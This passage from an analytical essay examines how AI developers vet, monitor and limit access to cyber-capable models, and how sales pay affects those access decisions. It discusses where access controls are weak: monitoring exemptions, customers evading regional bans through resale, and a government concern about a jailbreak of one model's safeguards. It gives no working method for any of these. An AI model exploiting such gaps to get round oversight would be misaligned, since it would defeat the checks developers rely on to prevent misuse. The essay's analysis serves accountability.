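That is a sensible test, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic applied it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new members. Some may have had good reasons for secrecy, since attackers could use a list of organisations searching for their own flaws. But without the names, outsiders also can't tell whether lobbying worked or whether existing large customers had an advantage.

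In August Anthropic began to offer customers the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and give customers only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. These customers can't give the model instructions, so they have much less opportunity to misuse it, and the seller needs to know less about them.

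Anthropic first gave access to about 50 invited organisations. Within six months, in October, it began accepting applications for direct access from any security researcher with a paid subscription. The slow start had a drawback, because other organisations could not look for flaws in the same way as members, who found at least 129,000 between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

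### What Anthropic checks now

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Each includes the Mythos models and relaxes some of the safeguards that normally block security work.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware | Authorised test attacks, building attack tools | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
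| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| Who reviews applications | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and the US government |

Applicants show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, they need evidence that they do red-team work, such as a professional accreditation or a redacted test report. Anthropic asks for sources it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. These checks are a clear improvement on the fentanyl access programme, which relied on the doctor's word.

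Some of the checks still depend on what the applicant says. For example, an organisation only has to attest that it runs background checks on its staff. Under the rules, the person who applies gives identity details, but up to 75 people may then use the model.

Anthropic may refuse an organisation whose identity it can't confirm or whose main business isn't defensive. An October version of its rules also lists the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or force the customer to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

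A screening process needs both appeals and monitoring of approved buyers, because reviewers will refuse some honest applicants and approve some criminals. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of whom are criminals. If reviewers catch nine of the criminals and wrongly refuse 5% of the honest applicants, they turn away about 500 honest people, who make up about 98% of those refused, and still approve one criminal.

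Anthropic acknowledged this problem in July, when its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected to refuse some eligible applicants by mistake and offered them an appeal form. The current rules don't mention an appeal against refusal. Applicants can instead try again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. This may correct many mistakes, but the rules don't guarantee a different reviewer. By contrast, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that people whose accounts the company has banned can send an appeal form to its Safeguards team.

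After approval, Anthropic monitors what customers do. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company normally keeps data for 30 days to allow safety monitoring. Automated systems flag suspicious activity for human review, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access.

However, some organisations are exempt from data retention and can use the programme internally without it. Only they can join for now through Amazon's Bedrock service, which doesn't yet support human review of flagged activity. They may be among the best-known and most trustworthy customers, but if one of them turned out to be a bad choice, Anthropic would have less evidence to help it find out.

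### OpenAI's wider gate

OpenAI started its programme two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes an access system based on identity and trust, with automated monitoring for suspicious activity. Security teams that needed a more capable or less restricted model could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

In April OpenAI added more access levels, with stricter verification for the more powerful tools. The highest level gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, far more than Anthropic then allowed, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI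 still decided whom to trust, however, and began with a limited group of vetted organisations and researchers.

Admitting more applicants helps more defenders, but it leaves less time to examine each one, so the developer has to rely more on monitoring. The table compares Anthropic's current rules with the programme OpenAI described in February and April.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Identity, business details, type of work, security controls | Identity and trustworthiness, with more checks at higher levels |
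| Who decides | Safeguards team signed at least one approval; US government helps review the top level | Not stated |
| Appeal against refusal | Not stated, but applicants can reapply | Not stated |
| Monitoring after access | Stored data, automated flags and human review, with some exemptions | Automated monitors |
| Separation from sales | Not stated | Not stated |

### Whether sales staff can influence the decision

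The best evidence that Anthropic's reviewers work outside sales is an email from the company to one applicant, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). The Safeguards team signed it, not an account manager. That is encouraging, though the signature doesn't show who took part in the decision. The email approved one organisation, only for the uses it had described, and Anthropic reserved the right to revoke the approval.

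Customers who want less monitoring still start by talking to sales or account staff, who may earn more if those customers buy more. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form, listed organisations without data retention as ineligible and referred them to their sales representative for more information. The current rules direct Bedrock customers who want an exemption from data retention to their account team.

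Anthropic's rules don't specify who grants these exemptions, whether that person has a revenue target, or whether a senior executive can overrule a refusal. OpenAI's announcements don't specify this either. These details matter because a separate team is not enough by itself, as Wells Fargo found.

I worry more about the exemptions than about the ordinary applications. An independent researcher who applies online may never speak to a salesperson, and his subscription is worth little to the company. A large customer that threatens to leave unless Anthropic stops storing its data is worth far more, and probably has a senior salesperson arguing for it. Either company could easily publish who decides such cases and how those people are paid.

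### Companies controlled from barred countries

Anthropic refused to sell in some countries, including China, even before it restricted Mythos. But Chinese companies kept using its models, for instance through subsidiaries registered elsewhere, so in September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to companies controlled from those countries, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those countries (Anthropic, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025).

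Anthropic mainly argued that governments could force such companies to share data or help their intelligence services, even if the companies' managers were honest. It also feared that the companies would use its models to train competing ones. The ban therefore served Anthropic's commercial interests as well as security, although it meant giving up paying customers.

An ownership rule is harder to apply than a ban based on addresses, because the seller may not know who owns a customer. Cadence had one customer's address on file for years without establishing who the customer was. An ownership rule will also exclude some harmless businesses, because it depends on who could put pressure on a company, not on what the company has done.

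In 2026 Anthropic began asking some customers for a photo ID and a selfie. The Information reported soon afterwards that businesses in China, including big technology firms, had continued to get around the restrictions, and that Anthropic had "quietly flourished" there as a result. The ownership ban had evidently not stopped barred users from getting access through resale and other routes, though the report gives no figures for this. An ID check makes such access harder, but it doesn't show who the person works for.

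The founder of a Beijing startup told The Information that he lost access to Anthropic's coding tool shortly after the new policy, though he wasn't sure the policy was the reason. That weekend he switched to a tool from OpenAI, which barred customers in the same countries but did not require ID. His case shows how a stricter seller can lose a customer to a rival without preventing the use it was worried about.

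### What the June order revealed about users

In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted customers and Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, to the public. Days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not tell from its records which users were foreign nationals.

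Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the government's order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The government was worried about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation.

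Anthropic knew which organisations held its accounts, but not the nationality of everyone who used them. Suppose an American bank builds Fable 5 into a search tool for its 5,000 employees, 200 of whom are foreign nationals. Anthropic sees requests from one customer, and only the bank knows who the foreign nationals are. Some of them may not know which model they are using. Anthropic could have asked every customer to sort its staff by nationality, but it would then have had to trust the answers. Cutting off everyone's access was also the safest course legally.

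It could distinguish between organisations much more easily, though the criteria were unclear. Techzine reported that some members kept access to the older Mythos Preview, which the order didn't explicitly mention, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency learned it could no longer join.

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and institutions were to regain access. The department did not specify how it had chosen them, according to GovCon Wire, so its selection process was no more transparent than the vendor's.

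The government then lifted the controls altogether, as Kelley and DiMolfetta reported on 1 July in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide that day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had worked with the government on the risks and promised to develop standards for future releases. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among customers across the industry at the sudden loss of access.

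The rules Anthropic introduced in October would make a similar order somewhat easier to follow. Red Team customers must name a team, use company accounts and limit the number of users, so they should at least have a list of the people involved. But the published rules don't require Anthropic to check each user's nationality, and Fable 5 is still open to the public.

### When the Pentagon rejected the limits

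A government can also be the customer who wants a restriction removed. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was willing to sell to the military but kept its bans on using its models to control weapons without a human or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democracy. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and held that the law, rather than a private supplier, should set the limits on military operations.

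There are reasonable arguments for both positions. Unlike a government, a company that can veto military decisions doesn't answer to voters or courts. But a supplier knows more than its customer about where its product fails, and the law may permit uses for which the product isn't safe.

When Anthropic refused to drop its limits, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Goldman (2026) reports in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that OpenAI's messaging was "safety theater". Because the Pentagon had found another supplier, how much protection Anthropic's refusal achieved depends on what OpenAI's contract allows.

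Anthropic could refuse more easily than most sellers. Its annualized revenue had nearly tripled in about two months, to more than $19 billion, and the Pentagon still needed its products. Goldman cites a *Washington Post* report that the military was using Claude during operations in Iran, as part of a targeting system built by the software company Palantir. Babu reported for Reuters that in May the Pentagon was deploying Mythos to repair government software while it hurried to stop using Anthropic's products. A small company that depended on one government contract would have found it much harder to refuse.

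Limits on use are also hard to enforce after the sale. Anthropic presumably could not see much of what the military did with Claude inside another company's system. If so, it had to rely mainly on the contract and the customer's willingness to follow it.

Nothing suggests that sales commission affected this dispute, which the two organisations' leaders conducted themselves. But a salesperson could lose commission in a similar case if her company turns down a customer on principle and leaves her quota unchanged. Her colleagues will then learn not to raise problems with their own customers.

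### Large firms and the power of vendors

The first members of Project Glasswing included some of the world's richest companies but only one bank. Smaller firms had reason to feel excluded. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the user forum for the coding tool Cursor, a security software developer complained that Anthropic's safeguards had made Cursor almost unusable. The developer tried Anthropic's form and was referred back to Cursor, which replied that it was working on verification and would offer it to large business customers first.

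The early choice is easier to defend than it looks, because fixing a widely used operating system also protects small firms. Anthropic's current rules are also less restrictive. An individual can apply for Defense Access, and a small testing firm without the usual accreditation can qualify with two certified testers, a year-old business registration and some evidence of recent work. Still, a two-person firm has to stop work to produce the paperwork, which a large company can assign to staff. I think the objection was strong in the spring and is now fairly weak for defensive work, but it remains serious for firms that want to build security products.

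Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos. Other firms need Anthropic's approval to build a security product on Mythos, and they can't yet apply to offer one that lets their customers give Mythos their own instructions. This restriction has a good safety reason, because Anthropic would not know who those customers were. But it also protects Anthropic from competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason matters.

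*Release tension* (2026) lists other commercial advantages of restricting access. A restricted model is harder for rivals to copy, its exclusivity is good marketing, and a company short of computing power can admit customers only when it has room for them. A company might therefore refuse an honest applicant for reasons unrelated to safety, and a salesperson might use the prospect of access to win a larger contract. I have seen no evidence that this has happened, but published criteria for access would make it harder.

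Axios called the two companies "kingmakers" because they now help decide which security firms can use the best tools. Involving the government limits that power but does not necessarily make the decisions fairer. The administration that helps vet Anthropic's top-level customers had tried to punish the company for its limits on military use, and it did not explain how it chose the trusted partners in June.

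Removing the access restrictions would be worse while these models can find serious flaws faster than people can fix them. It would be better to have someone independent hear appeals and check a sample of approvals. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the best home for Glasswing's work. If that body also reviewed access decisions, refused applicants could appeal to people who gain nothing from the sale. But it would need its own experts and funding, and large firms would lobby it too.

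## Pay plans compared on one doubtful AI deal

Reviewers who decide whether a customer may buy an AI system rely partly on what the salesperson tells them, and her pay affects how much she tells. In the earlier hypothetical example, the salesperson is just short of her quota when a customer offers to sign a $400,000 contract. The customer is vague about its users and wants the monitoring turned off. The contract would earn the firm a $240,000 margin but cause an expected $500,000 of harm.

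The table shows what she gains under five pay plans if the customer signs, and what she gains if she reports her doubts and a sales gate blocks the contract.

| Pay plan | Customer signs | She reports her doubts and the gate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commission | $52,500 | $0 |
| Salary only | $0 directly | $0 |
| Commission pool shared by ten sellers | $5,250 | $0 |
| Half deferred, and lost if the firm traces misuse to the sale | $52,447.50 on average | $0 |
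| Full credit for deals she refers to the gate | $52,500 | $52,500 |

### Commission, salary and a shared pool

Under ordinary commission, she loses $52,500 if she speaks up and the gate blocks the deal. The plan costs the firm nothing until she sells something, but she can game it by moving deals between periods or giving away safeguards. It also fails when the harm is rare and surfaces late.

A straight salary of $300,000 removes the direct reward, but she may still gain from the sale. Suppose beating quota raises her chance of promotion by 20 percentage points, and promotion would bring her an extra $50,000 a year for three years. The contract is then worth up to $30,000 to her, more than half of the old commission. The promotions and demotions of salaried advisers at Lloyds suggest that a firm can abolish commission and recreate most of the incentive this way without noticing. The firm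 also has to pay the full $300,000 in a bad year, and it may lose its best sellers to rivals, as GSK feared.

Sharing commission among ten sellers cuts her gain to $5,250, but, as with GSK's shared targets, it cuts the reward for honest sales by the same proportion. It also gives nine colleagues a stake in the doubtful contract. A colleague who reports it loses nothing under ordinary commission, but in the pool he loses $5,250 and costs each teammate the same amount. Pooling protects least when contracts are large. On a $4 million contract above quota, her share of the $600,000 pool would be $60,000, more than she now earns from the doubtful deal on her own.

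### When deferral starts to matter

Under the fourth plan, the firm pays her half the commission at signing and holds back the other $26,250. She loses that half if the firm traces misuse to the sale. With a 1% chance of misuse and a 20% chance of tracing it, she expects to lose $52.50. Even if the firm traced every case, she would expect to lose only $262.50, or 0.5% of her commission.

Two changes would make more difference. The firm could put more of her pay at risk, so that one bad sale also costs her deferred commission from other deals. It could also withhold pay when something more common than a disaster happens, such as a customer turning out to have misdescribed what it wanted the system for. If 30% of customers as vague as this one have done so, and a check within the year catches four in five of them, she has a 24% chance of losing her deferred pay.

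| Pay at risk | Expected loss at 0.2% | At 1% | At 24% | Chance at which she would refuse the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of this commission: $26,250 | $52.50 | $262.50 | $6,300 | None |
| Half of this year's commission: $97,500 | $195 | $975 | $23,400 | 54% |
| All of this year's commission: $195,000 | $390 | $1,950 | $46,800 | 27% |
| Half of three years' commission: $247,500 | $495 | $2,475 | $59,400 | 21% |

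The last row assumes that she exactly met quota in the two previous years. It is the only row where a 24% chance of losing the money outweighs the $52,500. In the first row, she would sign even if she were certain to be caught, because she keeps the half she received at signing.

Deferral is expensive for the firm because the seller will want higher pay to make up for the wait. If she discounts future money at 20% a year, $26,250 due in three years is worth about $15,200 to her today. The wait therefore costs her about $11,000, roughly 200 times as much as the original threat of forfeiture, and it reduces the value of her commissions on honest contracts by the same proportion. In the Indian loan experiment, a delay of only 90 days removed the extra diligence that quality pay had produced.

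The seller can game this plan by hiding problems until the firm releases her commission. If the firm keeps what it withholds, it also has a reason to find fault with customers whose sellers are owed a lot, and sellers may distrust the process. The firm could avoid this by paying forfeited commission into a fund it can't use.

### What the theory of deferred pay adds

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2015), in *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, model an employee who must win deals and take care over them. The employer sees at once whether she has won a deal, but learns about her care only gradually, as time passes without a bad event, so it knows more the longer it waits to pay her. Waiting to pay her costs money because she is more impatient than her employer.

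Suppose care over a customer costs her effort that she values at $1,000, and lowers the yearly rate of bad events from λ₁ to λ₂. She receives a bonus b after T years if nothing bad has happened, and discounts future money at a rate r. She will take care if

b × e^(−rT) × (e^(−λ₂T) − e^(−λ₁T)) ≥ $1,000

The part in brackets is how much more likely she is to collect the bonus if she was careful. It is zero at signing, so a bonus paid then gives her no reason to be careful, however large it is. The next table gives the smallest bonus that would get her to take care if she discounts at 15% a year. In the first column, care cuts the rate of serious misuse from 1% a year to 0.2%. In the second, it cuts the rate of a more common type of breach from 30% to 5%.

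| Wait before payment | Bonus needed, rare misuse | Bonus needed, common breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $146,000 | $5,500 |
| 3 years | $67,000 | $3,500 |
| 7 years | $53,000 | $4,900 |

For rare misuse, the bonus can't fall much below $53,000 whatever the date, so the firm would have to put about as much as her whole commission at risk to get $1,000 worth of care. For the more common breach, a few thousand dollars is enough, and waiting longer than about three years makes the bonus more expensive. The rates are my assumptions, but the gap between the columns is so large that an AI company should probably tie deferred pay to early and fairly frequent signs of a bad sale.

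The model also bears on whether to split commission between signing and later, as the fourth plan does. Such a split can be the cheapest arrangement only if winning deals takes enough effort and

μ < ½ × (1 − Δr/Δλ)

Here μ is how much diligence the firm wants, from 0 to 1. Δr is the gap between her discount rate and the firm's, and Δλ is the gap between the two rates of bad events. If the firm discounts at 8%, Δr is 0.07. For the common breach, Δλ is 0.25 and the right-hand side is 0.36, so a firm that wants only modest diligence might split the payment. For rare misuse, Δλ is 0.008 and the right-hand side is negative, so a split is never best, because the firm learns too slowly to justify the wait. The best plan in the model is then a single bonus, paid earlier when deals are harder to win.

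Hoffmann and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a regulator forces employers to defer bonuses. Employers respond by redesigning their pay plans, so deferral does not always lead to more diligence. A firm that was paying a large bonus at signing has to delay it, and may as well make it depend on how the deal turns out, which encourages care. A firm that was already paying only for care has to pay more for each additional bit of it, and may settle for less. Compulsory deferral therefore helps where the firm gives strong incentives to win deals, but can backfire where those incentives are weak, where the firm already bears most of the risk, or where one person wins deals and another screens them.

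AI sellers on steep commissions fit the favourable case. But *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022), a later study of bank managers by the same economists, finds that moderate requirements reliably improve risk management only if the manager has good enough alternatives elsewhere, and that stringent ones "unambiguously backfire". Good AI salespeople have such alternatives, so a short compulsory deferral might work for them, but the result doesn't support holding their pay for a decade. Both models also assume that everyone can see the bad event when it happens, but when someone misuses an AI system, the firm may never connect the harm with the sale.

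### The Justice Department's clawback programme

The United States has tried to encourage companies to use pay this way. *The Criminal Division’s Pilot Program Regarding Compensation Incentives and Clawbacks* (Department of Justice, 2023) set out a three-year trial that began on 15 March 2023. Any company that settled a criminal case with the division had to build compliance into its pay and bonuses, for example by refusing bonuses to staff who failed compliance requirements. A company could also reduce its fine by recovering pay from employees who broke the law, or from supervisors who knew about it or deliberately avoided finding out.

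Suppose a company owes a $50 million fine and is trying to recover $2 million of bonuses. It pays $48 million at first. If it has recovered $1.5 million by the end of the agreement, it keeps that money and pays the remaining $500,000 of the fine. If it tried in good faith and recovered nothing, prosecutors could forgive up to a quarter of the $2 million, so it would owe at least another $1.5 million.

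By November 2024, sixteen companies had agreed to change their pay systems, but only three had earned a lower fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Corporate Enforcement Note*. All three had withheld pay, and none got a reduction for clawing back a bonus already paid. One of the three, the software company SAP, had to defend the withholding in court. Companies told the department that a clawback lawsuit can cost more than it recovers, and that some countries protect an employee's pay even after a conviction. Wells Fargo also found it easier to cancel unpaid awards than to recover cash.

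The fine reductions were small. The chemical maker Albemarle saved $763,453 in a bribery case in which it paid a criminal fine of $98.2 million, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2023). Legal Dive reports that the money came from bonuses withheld from 16 employees, an average of about $48,000 each, and that SAP saved $109,000 on a fine of about $119 million. The programme aimed partly to move the cost of fines from shareholders to the people responsible, but less than 1% of the fine moved in each of these cases. Weinstein and Wells (2024), both defence lawyers, had argued in *Clawing Back the DOJ’s Compensation Clawback Pilot Program* that the fine reduction would not achieve its aims. The loss at Albemarle could still matter to an employee, since $48,000 is close to what the AI seller would earn from her doubtful contract.

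The Department of Justice considered the results positive, but its evidence is mostly that companies adopted new pay rules, with little on whether misconduct fell. One company reported more internal complaints after it made compliance part of annual reviews, which could be a good sign. Another stopped rewarding its commercial team for winning contracts and tied bonuses to ethics training and an annual integrity review. That is close to the salary plan, but the department does not name the company or give figures on how its sales and conduct changed.

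It is unclear whether the programme still exists. Its three years ended in March 2026, but a month later the Department of Justice's *Corporate Enforcement* page still described it as a three-year initiative and mentioned neither an extension nor an end. On 10 March the department had issued a single enforcement policy for nearly all corporate crime. In its press release, the department said the new policy superseded those specific to one part of the department, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026). Those might include the pilot. Under the new policy, the department still expects companies to find and address the root cause of misconduct and to discipline staff, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. If the root cause was a sales quota, a company would presumably have to address it.

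The department's general guidance on judging compliance programmes may matter more to AI companies, since it doesn't depend on the pilot. Prosecutors ask whether a company defers pay, whether it has recovered any after misconduct, and how much money its compliance incentives have affected. The last question is useful because a company can easily write a forfeiture clause and never use it. The department still listed the guidance as current in April 2026.

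On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced additional guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the nine-page memo creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular compliance structure. Companies should be able to tell prosecutors what their AI systems are authorised to do, which tools they use to track risks and how managers respond to incidents. Neither the announcement nor Smalley's report mentions sales pay. But the memo treats AI like any other product under existing law, so prosecutors investigating an AI company could presumably ask the usual questions about its commissions.

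How much companies fear those questions depends on enforcement. *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases* (Jaeger, 2026) reports a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen that includes investigations, lawsuits and settlements from the previous administration. A discount on a fine is worth little to a company that doesn't expect to be fined. An AI developer that wanted its sales pay to be credible could instead put its pay rules in its published safety framework, where customers and employees could see whether it kept to them.

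### Credit for referring a deal

Under the fifth plan, the firm credits her with the sale even if its reviewers refuse the contract. The effect of this depends on how much what she tells the reviewers influences their decision. Suppose they would refuse this contract nine times in ten if she passed on her doubts, and one time in ten if she didn't. Under ordinary commission, passing them on would reduce her expected earnings by 80% of $52,500, or $42,000. If the firm paid half commission on refused contracts, she would lose $21,000. At full commission she would lose nothing, but she would gain nothing either, so the plan still relies on her wanting to do the right thing.

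A seller could game this plan by referring many customers she knows the reviewers will refuse. If she is already above quota, she could collect $150,000 for each refused $1 million prospect. She might even prefer these customers, since they won't complain to her later about the product. The firm could limit credit to customers who have signed an order at a normal price, pay nothing for buyers who are plainly barred, and cap the number of credits a year. Each limit leaves some gap. For example, a friendly company could sign an order that it expects the reviewers to refuse, and a seller who has used up her credits is back on ordinary commission.

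If the harm figures are right, refusing the doubtful contract avoids an expected loss of $260,000, the difference between the harm and the margin. The firm owes her $52,500 whether the gate approves or refuses, so the plan's extra cost comes from referrals that would never have become sales. The $260,000 would cover almost five such referrals of the same size. But a firm that expected to pay only $100,000 towards the harm would have no commercial reason to set up the gate.

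A cheaper version would count the refused $400,000 towards her quota but pay no commission on it and leave it out of the accelerator. She would still give up the $52,500, but she would not miss her quota and risk her job for turning away a bad customer, as a Wells Fargo banker might have feared. She would also have less reason to invent referrals. I would start with this version and pay partial commission only if sellers still kept quiet. I know of no company that has tested either version, so I can support them only with arithmetic.

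Neither version helps if the seller notices nothing wrong or the customer lies convincingly. Some contracts should therefore go to the review gate whatever the seller thinks of them, including any where the customer asks for less monitoring or won't identify the users. For these contracts, the credit mainly affects how candid she is with the reviewers.

### What the reviewers earn

All this assumes that the reviewers are willing to refuse, and even a small share of the sales bonus can give them a large incentive to approve. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus of 0.5% on the sales that she approves. Approving the doubtful contract brings her $2,000, compared with the seller's $52,500. But a seller may meet one such customer in a year, while the reviewer handles such customers from every seller. If 40 doubtful contracts of this size reach her, she earns $80,000 by approving them all.

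A fixed salary doesn't solve the problem if she reports to the head of sales. He sets her raise and budget, and every refusal makes his own target harder to reach. The risk officer in Wells Fargo's branch business was in much the same position. The head of sales will also want fewer referral credits if they come out of the sales budget, so the money should come from somewhere else.

A reviewer can also be too strict. If her employer would blame her for a disaster but never for a lost customer, she is safest refusing anything unusual. Each legitimate $400,000 contract she turns away costs the firm $240,000 of margin and leaves the customer without the product. A bonus for refusals would make this worse, and a bonus for speed would push her towards whichever answer takes less work.

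Good judgement is hard to reward directly because bad customers are rare. If 1% of buyers are dangerous, a reviewer who handles 200 contracts a year will meet about two. A reviewer who spots 90% of dangerous buyers has an 81% chance of catching both, compared with 25% for one who spots only half, so a single year's record is weak evidence of which kind of reviewer she is. The firm could learn more by planting test applications among real ones, much as British banks sent mystery shoppers to their own branches. With 20 planted bad buyers, the better reviewer would catch about 18 and the weaker one about ten. Planting honest buyers with odd paperwork would show which reviewers refuse too often. Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests, so the firm would have to keep making new ones.

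Deferring a reviewer's bonus, as a firm might do for its sellers, could be a mistake. She doesn't have to win customers, and that is one of the situations where Hoffmann and colleagues find that compulsory deferral can reduce diligence. A good salary and a modest bonus based on the results of the test applications would probably work better, since the firm gets those results within weeks.

The same care has to extend to anyone who can overrule her. A refusal means little if the seller can appeal to an executive whose bonus depends on the quarter's revenue. Most chief executives have a large stake in sales, and changing reviewers' pay won't change that. The company could at least require anyone who overrules a refusal to send the board written reasons and the seller's original notes on the customer.
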